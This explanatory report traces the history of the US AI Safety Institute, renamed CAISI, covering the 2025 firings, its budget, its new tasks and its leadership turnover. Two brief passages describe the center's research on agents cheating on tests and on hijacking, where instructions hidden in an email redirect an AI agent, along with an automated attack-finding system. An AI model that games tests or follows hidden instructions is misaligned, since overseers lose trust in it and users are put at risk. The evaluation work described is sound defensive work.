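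In November 2026, ABC News called the unit "tiny" but gave no staff number. NIST's careers page describes its teams as small. Both descriptions fit an appropriation of $10 million, but neither shows whether the unit grew or shrank after the hiring round.

A useful headcount would separate federal employees from contractors, borrowed staff and guests. NIST as a whole has about one guest, student or postdoctoral researcher for every employee. At that ratio, a unit with 25 employees would have about 50 people working there. The AI unit's share of guests may be lower because of the citizenship rule and the sensitivity of its tests.

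The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Even if CAISI spent its whole $10 million on staff, at IFP's lower cost per person, it could employ only about a quarter of that technical headcount. CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News, but the staffing gap may be smaller because the UK institute also pays for a large amount of computing and outside research.

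## The probationary firings of 2025

In February 2025, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and reporters expected the cut to include most of the AI Safety Institute's staff. On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 NIST employees, and according to the best evidence, none of them worked at the institute. Many later accounts confuse the planned cut with the March dismissals.

### Why a new office was exposed

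A new federal employee normally serves one year of probation. In the excepted service, the trial period is two years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emergency Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2025). Most federal workers can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Probationary employees can do so only on a few grounds, which makes them an obvious first choice for dismissal when an agency wants to shrink quickly.

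The institute had employed staff for only about a year, so hardly anyone it had hired from outside the government could have finished even the shorter probation. Employees who transferred from other offices weren't always safe either, because recently promoted employees can also count as probationary. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the office was new.

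The pressure to dismiss such employees came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. On January 20, 2025, OPM gave agencies four days to list everyone on probation. In mid-February it told them to dismiss those they had not identified as "mission-critical", first by February 13 and then by February 17. Agencies could ask OPM for exemptions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, which was investigating two recent air crashes, kept all 20 of its probationary employees this way. It is unclear whether NIST asked for an exemption for the institute.

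### The plan reported on February 19

Two days after OPM's second deadline, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was about to make large cuts. Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* cited unnamed sources and gave a total of 497, about one in seven of NIST's 3,400 employees. The total included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of NIST's offices under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to expand American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios gave no number for the institute but wrote that the cuts meant it "is gutted".

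Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious. It reported that NIST was preparing to fire "as many as roughly 500" people and that some had received verbal notice that day, but some of its sources said officials had not finally decided the scope. It said the institute's staff "could" also face cuts.

The reported list suggests a broad sweep rather than a move against the institute because of its work, although Axios thought it was too early to tell. Axios' sources said all of NIST's probationary employees expected dismissal, including postdocs and semiconductor staff whose jobs had little in common with AI testing. There was some reason to suspect that the institute was a target, because Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the administration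 had left the institute's staff out of its delegation.

By February 27, the outlook for the institute had improved. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that technical staff might be spared, which would cover the institute because all its employees had technical expertise. Axios' sources also said that three Republican senators had pushed back against gutting NIST. Two of them, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had backed the institute's funding from the start.

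### The 73 dismissals

The firings came on Monday, March 3. Axios reported that 73 probationary employees lost their jobs, 42 of them in the semiconductor offices, and that "no technical staff were included". Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two figures, also from unnamed sources.

| | Reported plan, February 19 | Reported dismissals, March 3 |
|---|---|---|
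| NIST, total | 497 | 73 |
| Semiconductor offices | 57% of incentives staff, 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 | No figure |
| AI Safety Institute | No figure, but "gutted" | No known dismissals |

The dismissals thus came to about 15 percent of the planned number and 2 percent of NIST's workforce. One fired employee told Nextgov that two-thirds of the semiconductor staff had lost their jobs, but that is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the main semiconductor office was expected to lose two-fifths of its staff, counting about 20 people who had resigned.

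The best evidence on the institute comes from the day after the firings, when Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the institute was mostly probationary employees and had "so far been spared". (DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk.) This fits the earlier report that the firings included no technical staff.

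One or two of the institute's administrative or policy employees could still have been among the 31 people dismissed outside the semiconductor offices. The claim that everyone at the institute was technical was probably loose, since its first director had been an economic adviser. The Oregon congressional delegation (2025) asked Lutnick on March 20 to confirm the total and break it down by office. If he replied, the breakdown doesn't seem to have become public.

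Axios credited the institute's survival to pressure from Congress, support from technology companies and the staff's technical skills. Some former officials also saw a good sign in the agreement the institute had signed under Biden with Musk's AI company, xAI. These explanations are plausible, but they don't explain why the total for the rest of NIST also fell so far. One possible reason is that on February 27, four days before the firings, a federal judge found that OPM's instructions to other agencies were probably illegal.

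### The lawsuits

Labor unions and other groups had sued OPM in California on February 19, the day the NIST plan became public. Judge William Alsup's February 27 ruling covered a few agencies, and the Commerce Department was not among those Nextgov listed. The department could therefore go ahead with the firings on March 3 without openly defying the ruling, though the fired employee complained to Nextgov that NIST was ignoring the court.

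In a second lawsuit, nineteen states and the District of Columbia argued in a Maryland court that the government had carried out mass layoffs without giving the states the notice the law requires. On March 13, Judge James Bredar ordered 18 agencies to reinstate their probationary employees by the following Monday. *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), confirmed that this order covered NIST.

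Bredar's order allowed agencies to put reinstated employees on leave instead of returning them to work. The Commerce Department told the court that it had dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees up to March 3. It soon brought back 27 and was placing the other 764 on paid leave, according to States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back* (2025). The department planned to return them to full duty within a week.

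On April 1, Bredar extended the protection but limited it to people who lived or worked in the states that had sued (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Trump Administration for Mass Firings*, 2025). That limit would have mattered little at NIST, because its two main campuses are in Maryland and Colorado, which had both sued.

The protection lasted eight more days, until an appeals court suspended Bredar's order on April 9. The Commerce Department then began firing people again. Douglas and Volcovici of Reuters saw a memo in which the department told employees it was "reverting" each dismissal to its original date. Their report covers employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another Commerce agency. The 73 NIST employees were probably treated the same way, but neither Reuters nor The Hill's *Commerce refires probationary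 employees as court order lifts* (2025) mentions them.

The two cases ended within days of each other in September 2025, with opposite results. On September 8, the appeals court's majority sent the Maryland case back with instructions to dismiss it (Wilkinson, 2025). The court held that the states had no standing to sue over the firings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*, so it did not decide whether the firings were lawful.

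Alsup settled that question in his own court on September 12, finding that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to dismiss more than 25,000 people and had told them to cite poor performance without checking anyone's performance. He did not order reinstatement, partly because the Supreme Court had blocked his earlier attempt and partly because many of the employees had found other work. He instead required agencies to correct personnel files and tell each person in writing that the dismissal was not based on personal performance. He also barred agencies from backdating a second firing to the date of the first, as the Commerce Department had done. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* lists Commerce among the agencies in the case.

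Alsup's ruling gives the AI unit only modest protection. He barred OPM from ordering other agencies to dismiss their staff, but an agency can still dismiss its own probationary employees if it makes the decision itself and follows the law, so a commerce secretary could try again to empty the unit.

### Departures by other routes

NIST lost far more people in 2025 through other departures than through the probationary firings. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used federal personnel data to show that the agency shrank by 17 percent that year and more than 700 people left. About 80 of them used the deferred resignation program, which let employees resign early in the year and keep their pay and benefits through September 30, or through December 31 if they were eligible to retire. NIST completed no formal layoffs (reductions in force).

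If the 73 dismissals are part of the total, more than 500 people left in other ways, such as retiring, resigning without the special offer or reaching the end of a fixed-term appointment. Zhang warns that the data might not yet include everyone who accepted deferred resignation, so that number may rise.

NIST offered early retirement and cash payments for leaving, and some of its most experienced people retired early. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST's computer security division had lost more than 20 percent of its 95 federal employees by spring 2025, including those who took the deferred resignation offer. The division's chief, Matthew Scholl, left on April 30 after two decades at the agency. Few people at the AI Safety Institute could have retired early, because early retirement requires long government service.

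There is no public count for the institute. If it had shrunk at NIST's average rate, an office of 30 people would have lost about five. The true rate could have been higher, because AI engineers can easily find better-paid work, or lower, because people who had joined a few months earlier might have wanted to stay.

#### Did the threat drive people out?

Some observers think the February plan did damage even though NIST never carried it out. The best testimony comes from the National Science Foundation, which laid off 170 people on February 18. Jesus Soriano, who led the employees' union there, said colleagues were "terrified" and that the union heard every day of someone leaving because of the instability (Zhang, 2025, *NSF Begins Reinstating Some Probationary Employees After Mass Layoffs*). Soriano had an interest in stressing the harm, and the foundation had just lost a tenth of its workforce.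 Still, institute staff had at least as many other job options as the foundation's scientists and, in most cases, as little legal protection.

The threat also lasted much longer than two weeks. In late February the White House told agencies to plan for large-scale layoffs, with drafts due in March and April, and NIST employees were still waiting for the outcome when Scholl left. During the government shutdown that autumn, the Commerce, Energy and Health departments together issued about 1,300 layoff notices, which a court blocked. For most of the year, an engineer deciding whether to stay at the institute would have had to consider the chance of losing the job.

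But NIST's departures had other causes, including the resignation offers, the gap in pay and the change in AI policy. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had announced she was leaving about two weeks before the plan became public, so the plan can't explain her departure, the best-known one. In late February the institute was still studying the national security risks of advanced models, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary testing commitments, according to Axios' sources. The threat probably led some people to leave the institute and deterred some applicants, but nobody has measured how many.

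### The case for the cuts and the case against

The administration argued that probation exists so that agencies can let people go. Federal rules required agencies to use the period "as fully as possible" to judge a new employee's fitness. The Justice Department argued that states had no business interfering in decisions about federal staff, and that each agency had made its own choices. The general argument is sound, since probation means little if managers can't dismiss people during it. But Alsup found that the government's records mentioned no performance problem for any of the people dismissed on OPM's instructions.

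Republicans also made the political argument that the government was too big and that the institute in particular had the wrong purpose. Trump signed an order on February 11 to remove "waste, bloat, and insularity" from the government. A spokesman for Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Axios that committee Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion" that AI is unsafe.

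At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and had called for a "light-touch" approach based on standards (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Meyer's request for comment, so it is hard to know how they would have justified dismissing the people who did that work.

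Critics mainly objected that the government would lose rare skills and save almost nothing. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that NIST's experts on dangerous AI were mostly new because the government had only recently begun the work. Firing the newest employees would therefore remove those who knew most about the subject. He called the savings "trivial", and the institute's appropriation, which was less than 1 percent of NIST's funding, supports his claim.

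Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, told Axios that even an administration that wanted a different AI policy would need technical staff to carry it out. This seems the most persuasive reply to Cruz because it doesn't depend on agreeing with Biden about the risks. Lutnick did something similar in June, when he kept the unit and changed its mission.

In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) disputed another argument for the layoffs, that removing cautious officials would speed up American AI, because NIST carries out policies that others set. Dismissing the institute's staff would also have removed no legal obstacle for companies, since its testing was voluntary. Frazier added that a weaker federal government might encourage states to pass their own AI laws, which the administration wanted even less.

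Technology trade groups also opposed the cuts. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) describes two letters they sent in the week after the firings, one stressing cybersecurity and the other American leadership in AI. Three House Democrats had written to Lutnick on February 25, mostly about semiconductors and competition with China.

### How later accounts changed the story

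Coverage of the February plan soon began to treat it as if it had already been carried out. Axios reported in its headline that NIST was preparing to make cuts, but its article described the institute's ruin in the present tense. A day later, Meyer wrote in Fortune that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for", though he qualified this with an "if". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, turned the sources' expectation into a prediction in its title and wrongly called the institute a regulator.

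Frazier's article first described the layoffs as planned, but later referred to Trump "firing hundreds of AI experts". NIST had not carried out the plan at that point, and most of the 497 people on the list were probably not AI experts, since it covered new employees across the whole agency. Frazier's comparison with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022 therefore makes the potential loss of AI talent look much larger than it was.

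The other common mistake is to attribute the 73 dismissals to the institute. EA Crux Project's summary of the institute's history says the institute got a new name and focus after "NIST layoffs affecting 73 staff". The wording is accurate, but readers of a history of the institute will naturally assume the institute lost those people.

At most 31 of the 73 fired employees could have come from the institute, because the other 42 worked in the semiconductor offices. The number may have been lower, since the firings reportedly spared technical staff. IFP estimates that the institute's appropriation paid for only about 28 employees, so it may not have had 73 in total.

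## The June 2025 reorganization and the growth of the workload

Three months after the firings that spared the institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and revised its mission, but no one has documented any additional funding. Since then, the White House has assigned it more work, and more AI companies have agreed to let it test their models.

### A new name on June 3, 2025

The name leaked before the announcement still included "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two unnamed sources, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. In that draft, the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including its work with other countries.

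Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name. It is unclear who removed the word, or whether the administration had ever settled on the leaked name.

Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he wrote, although the office had no power to limit anyone. In the next sentence, he promised that the center would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory in an opinion piece the next day.

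### The two missions compared

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, has the best short statement of the old mission. The table compares that statement with Lutnick's list of tasks. The row on synthetic content comes from Biden's executive order.

| Subject | The institute, 2024 | The center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Evaluate and enhance American AI innovation while keeping it secure |
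| Companies | Voluntary access to major models before and after release; feedback on safety | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; industry's main contact in government for testing |
| Risks | "A range of risk areas", and ways to reduce them | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Their capabilities, spread, security flaws, backdoors and use for foreign influence |
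| Guidelines | For safe innovation | For security, plus help with voluntary industry standards |
| Other countries | Close work with the British institute | Opposition to burdensome foreign rules; American dominance of AI standards |
| Synthetic content | One of NIST's assignments under Biden's order | Not mentioned |

Lutnick kept the institute's basic method of testing models with their developers' consent and writing guidance from what it learned. His largest addition was work on foreign models, which makes up two of the six tasks he gave CAISI.

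He didn't define "demonstrable". A narrow reading excludes harms that nobody has seen, such as a model escaping its developer's control. But he introduced his three examples with "such as", so the list was open. The staff continued to study some misbehavior by AI systems themselves. By March 2026, NIST reported that they had published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. The careers page still lists "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, among the risks the Agent Security team assesses.

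Work on agent hijacking also continued after the institute was renamed. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They described their first experiments in January 2025, before the name change. They also built a system that finds attacks automatically by keeping the most successful ones and varying them. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. The center has used it to compare American and Chinese models, and NIST reported that the Chinese ones were much more vulnerable.

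### Continuation or retreat

According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new center a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took its focus on vulnerabilities and model testing as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. Carson's group campaigns for a well-funded testing office, so it had reason to present the change in a way that both parties could support. But the leaked draft and the hijacking research support his reading.

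Carvao thought the administration had shifted the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also described a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI, although the center would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

Carson seems right about what the staff do each day, and Carvao about what the administration wants from the center. The 2024 agreements were partly meant to find ways to reduce a model's risks, whereas Lutnick's list is mostly about measuring capabilities and finding security flaws. The results that the center publicizes have also changed how its work appears. NIST's March 2026 slides and the center's web page highlight individual assessments only of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The center tests American models too, but the public sees much less of the results.

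### No sign of new money or posts

Axios suggested that the resources the administration put into NIST would reveal more about its priorities than a name. Neither Lutnick's statement nor the slides that NIST's acting director showed the agency's advisers a week later included a budget figure or a number of positions.

The budget record doesn't show an increase either. NIST was then on a full-year continuing resolution, and Congress later gave the center the same $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026 as it had given the institute for fiscal 2024. MacKenzie pointed out that Trump's fiscal 2026 request maintained funding for AI research. That was better than most of NIST would have received under the request, but it was not an increase.

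Lutnick couldn't easily have added staff, because the federal hiring freeze lasted until October. The first proposal for more posts came in the fiscal 2027 budget request. The House Appropriations Committee has since approved a smaller increase for the center, but Congress has not passed a final bill.

### Seventeen tasks, one of them printed twice

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommends actions to agencies across the government. NIST's careers page describes "seventeen taskings" for the center. The plan names the center in 17 recommended actions, but one of them, on building and updating national security tests, appears word for word in two places, so there are 16 different tasks. The center has partners in most of them.

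| The center's role | Tasks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | 4 | Testing advanced models for national security risks; assessing adversaries' systems; checking Chinese models for propaganda and censorship; holding meetings on evaluation at least twice a year |
| Included in NIST's role | 2 | Guidance for agencies that evaluate AI themselves; adding AI to standards for incident response |
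| Sharing the work | 6 | Intelligence on foreign AI projects; protecting American AI companies; secure data center standards; a hackathon; recruiting researchers; building national security tests |
| Supporting or advising | 4 | A Defense Department research program; a network for sharing threat information; an intelligence community standard; instructions for responding to cyber incidents |

The count of 17 therefore overstates the workload. For the last task in the table, for example, the center is only one of several offices that other agencies' security chiefs should consult. But the four tasks that the center leads include testing models, which needs the most technical staff. Several tasks also have no end date. Once the center has built a test, somebody has to run it on each new model and replace it when it becomes too easy for newer models.

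NIST counts more than 25 actions in the plan that name the agency. About two-thirds of them name CAISI, which has a little over 1 percent of NIST's laboratory money. Other parts of NIST have taken on some of the work. In its March 2026 slides, NIST counted webinars by its Information Technology Laboratory, one of which had more than 1,700 registrants, toward the task of holding meetings.

By then, the center had released draft guidance on automated evaluations, and NIST listed further publications on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release. A request for advice on securing AI agents had brought in about 400 submissions, which staff had to read. The center was also preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Work on secure data centers was less advanced, and NIST's plan still started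 with a workshop and a study of gaps in existing standards.

### More companies and more than 40 evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements on August 29, 2024. NIST said they would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. By March 2026, the agency's slides listed three such agreements with leading AI companies. The third was probably with xAI, which had signed an agreement under Biden. NIST also got waivers of the companies' terms of service so that staff could try to get around the models' safeguards.

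On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The new agreements raised the number of companies from two in 2024 to five. Meta was not among them, and Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging it to submit its models in late June.

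Each agreement adds recurring work, because the company will keep releasing models. The tests are also more demanding than running a public benchmark. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that it can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings.

The May announcement is also the official source for the often-repeated figure of more than 40 evaluations, which NIST gave as a running total. The figure includes tests of advanced models that companies had not yet released, as well as tests done after release. It may exceed the number of models tested, since the center could have tested one model several times.

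If the count began with the first agreements, 40 evaluations in 20 months comes to about two a month. NIST hasn't published totals by year, so it's impossible to tell whether the pace rose after the renaming. The total is also hard to compare with NIST's plan, in its fiscal 2027 budget submission, to publish four to eight reports in 2027. Most of the evaluations evidently never became public reports, even before the center stopped publishing its research in 2026.

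The center has also taken on work for other agencies. In March 2026, it agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models on USAi, a secure platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes tests of performance and security in federal employees' tasks, and tools for agencies to check systems they are already using. NIST mentioned no payment. If there was none, the center is doing this work with its own appropriation.

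None of these measures shows the center's total workload, and some may overstate its growth, because an agreement with a company can go unused and a partner can do most of the work on a shared task. Still, in May 2026 the center had agreements with two and a half times as many companies as in August 2024. It also had a list of White House tasks that didn't exist in 2024, while the ceiling on its annual appropriation was the same.

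### The British budget and IFP's estimates

British figures support the Associated Press estimate, carried by ABC News, that the center has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or $82.5 million to $89.1 million at $1.25 to $1.35 to the pound. That is 8.3 to 8.9 times the center's $10 million budget, or 7.5 to 8.1 times if the budget is $11.0 million, as NIST reports.

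The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which probably makes the practical gap larger. But it has a broader research program. It studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, how models influence people and how society can withstand misuse, and it awards grants for outside research. The center doesn't have to pay for all of that, so its funding for each task isn't necessarily an eighth of the British institute's.

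IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This comparison is weak because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government.

IFP's estimates of what the assigned tasks would cost, $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million for a fully equipped one, are more useful. For the equipped version, IFP prices four groups of work:

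| Work | Annual cost, equipped center |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |

These total $52.0 million. IFP's allowances for overhead, contracts and computing would add about $15.5 million, which leaves roughly $16.5 million for leadership, operations and other support staff, including their share of those allowances.

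The limited center would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. It would not contribute to the Defense Department's research program or the hackathon. It could do little to add AI to incident response standards or protect companies' AI secrets, and it would have only a small part in the network for sharing threat information. Although it would cost more than twice the current appropriation, it would leave five of the Action Plan's 16 tasks wholly or mostly undone.

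The $84 million estimate is very close to the British budget, but the match is weaker evidence for the estimate because IFP used British staffing levels to check its own. IFP may also be too optimistic in assuming that tests will last for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can move to other work once they have built the first set. Models are improving so fast that a test can become too easy well before then. OpenAI, whose models the center evaluates, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported.

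### Sharing the work

A small center might be enough if others did more of the testing. IFP allows for this in its estimates. It expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it assigns few of the center's staff to measuring general capabilities, which companies already do well.

The White House has also given some of the most sensitive work to other agencies. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, described the order in a letter and asked the administration to let the NSA and the center work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's cybersecurity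 expertise but argued that the center had earned AI companies' trust and helped outside researchers.

Lutnick had assigned the center only unclassified evaluations, so the order need not duplicate the center's work. The NSA has far more money and people for classified testing. But other agencies aren't always ready to help. According to IFP, CISA, whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release.

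Outside companies can also build tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, which makes tools for evaluating models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it had announced with the institute in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

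Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" repeat the exercise in other fields. But Scale presumably has a commercial interest in doing so, and the first benchmark took about 20 months from the announcement of the partnership. The government chose chemistry as the subject, its staff worked alongside Scale's researchers, and Fenkell said that officials must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. A partner like Scale can save the center much of the labor of writing a test, but the center still needs people who can judge the test's quality.

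AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could take over some routine checks of American models, and they might cover Meta, which had not signed with the center in June. But an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has an incentive to be lenient, and the companies in the agreement have no reason to pay for tests of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models.

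## Directors, departures and the move toward White House control

The unit took on most of its new work without a permanent director. It had one for about 15 of the 37 months from November 2023 to early December 2026, and for three of the 22 months after its first director left. In 2026 two White House officials gained a say in running it, and the administration told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

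### The succession

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. NIST dates the announcement to February 7, 2024, about three months after the institute was founded.

| Period | Director | In charge | Length |
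|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 7, 2024 | None yet | Laurie Locascio, as director of NIST | 3 months |
| February 7, 2024 to February 5, 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Kelly | 12 months |
| February 5, 2025 to April 2026 | Vacant | No known acting director for the unit; Craig Burkhardt was acting director of NIST in June 2025 | 14.5 months |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Burns, at least nominally | 4 days |
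| Late April to July 20, 2026 | Chris Fall | Fall | 3 months |
| Since July 20, 2026 | Vacant | Arvind Raman, director of NIST, as acting director | 4.5 months by early December |

Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn and left on February 5, 2025, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). She doesn't seem to have given a reason. But she had come from Biden's White House, and about two weeks earlier Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work.

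The longest vacancy followed, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that month that NIST had no permanent leader either. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had left in January to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit that coordinates voluntary standards (FedScoop, *NIST Director Laurie Locascio to depart in January*). NIST also had acting heads of finance, legal affairs, facilities and standards coordination, according to slides it showed its outside advisers in June (NIST, 2025).

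NIST doesn't seem to have named an acting director for the unit itself during this time. In March 2026, NIST had Andrew Kane, the chief of staff, introduce the center to its advisers. Kane may have been running it day to day, though his title alone doesn't establish that.

The staff kept working while the director's post was empty. The unit got through the 2025 firings, received the White House's list of tasks and opened its largest known hiring round. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came less than two weeks after news of Fall's selection, so staff had probably negotiated most of the terms before Fall arrived. A director is probably needed more outside the unit, to argue for its budget and defend its work when other agencies want to take it over, and both tasks became pressing in 2026.

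### Four days in April

Accounts differ on how Burns lost the job and whether Burns had properly started it. According to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, Ian Duncan reported in The Washington Post that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days. MeriTalk reports that, according to the Post, the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and had earlier worked at OpenAI.

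The Commerce Department's account is milder. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave the center, but the site later removed that line.

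Both accounts could be right about the timing, since someone four days into a federal job may well still be filling in forms, but they disagree about who made the decision and why. The Post's account seems more likely because it explains the sudden switch, which the department's statement does not, and because ABC News also wrote in November that the director had been "hired and then fired within days". Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed the work at Anthropic, so if the White House learned of it only after Burns started, the Commerce Department had probably not cleared its choice with the White House.

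The episode may also have made recruitment harder, because researchers at AI companies now have to consider whether a dispute between their employer and the administration could end a government career in its first week.

### Fall's three months

Fall had a more conventional background for the job. According to MeriTalk, Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall had also held posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

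Fall resigned on Monday, July 20, 2026. Quartz reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

The department hadn't mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be the center's "next Director". The search supports the official's account, because it must have begun before Fall resigned. But the department could also have started searching because it had lost confidence in Fall, or because Fall had privately given notice. If the job was temporary, the unit's only permanent director has been Kelly, who served for 12 months, or about a third of the unit's existence.

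Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become NIST's director on June 30, less than three weeks before taking on the second job. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* points out that both jobs are demanding. The arrangement has one advantage for the unit's budget, since NIST's director has a large say in how the agency divides its laboratory money. But Raman also has to represent laboratories that would lose money under Trump's 2027 request, whereas a separate director could argue for the unit alone.

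The department told Axios that it expected to announce a successor "in the coming weeks". ABC News reported on November 8 that Raman was still acting director. There was no sign of an appointment by December 5, almost 20 weeks after Fall resigned.

### What became of the 2024 leadership

Raimondo named seven leaders for the institute in 2024. Locascio left in the same months as Kelly and Tabassi and is sometimes counted with them, but she led NIST as a whole. The table takes its posts from the department's two announcements, including the NIST list from April 2024.

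| Person | Post in 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the institute | Left February 5, 2025 |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer of the institute; also NIST's chief AI adviser | Joined the Brookings Institution on March 10, 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the institute | Still in the post in July 2026 |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser to the institute | Left after about a year |
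| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff of the institute | No longer chief of staff by March 2026 |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer of the institute | No known date |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement at the institute | No known date |
| Laurie Locascio | Director of NIST | Left in January 2025 |

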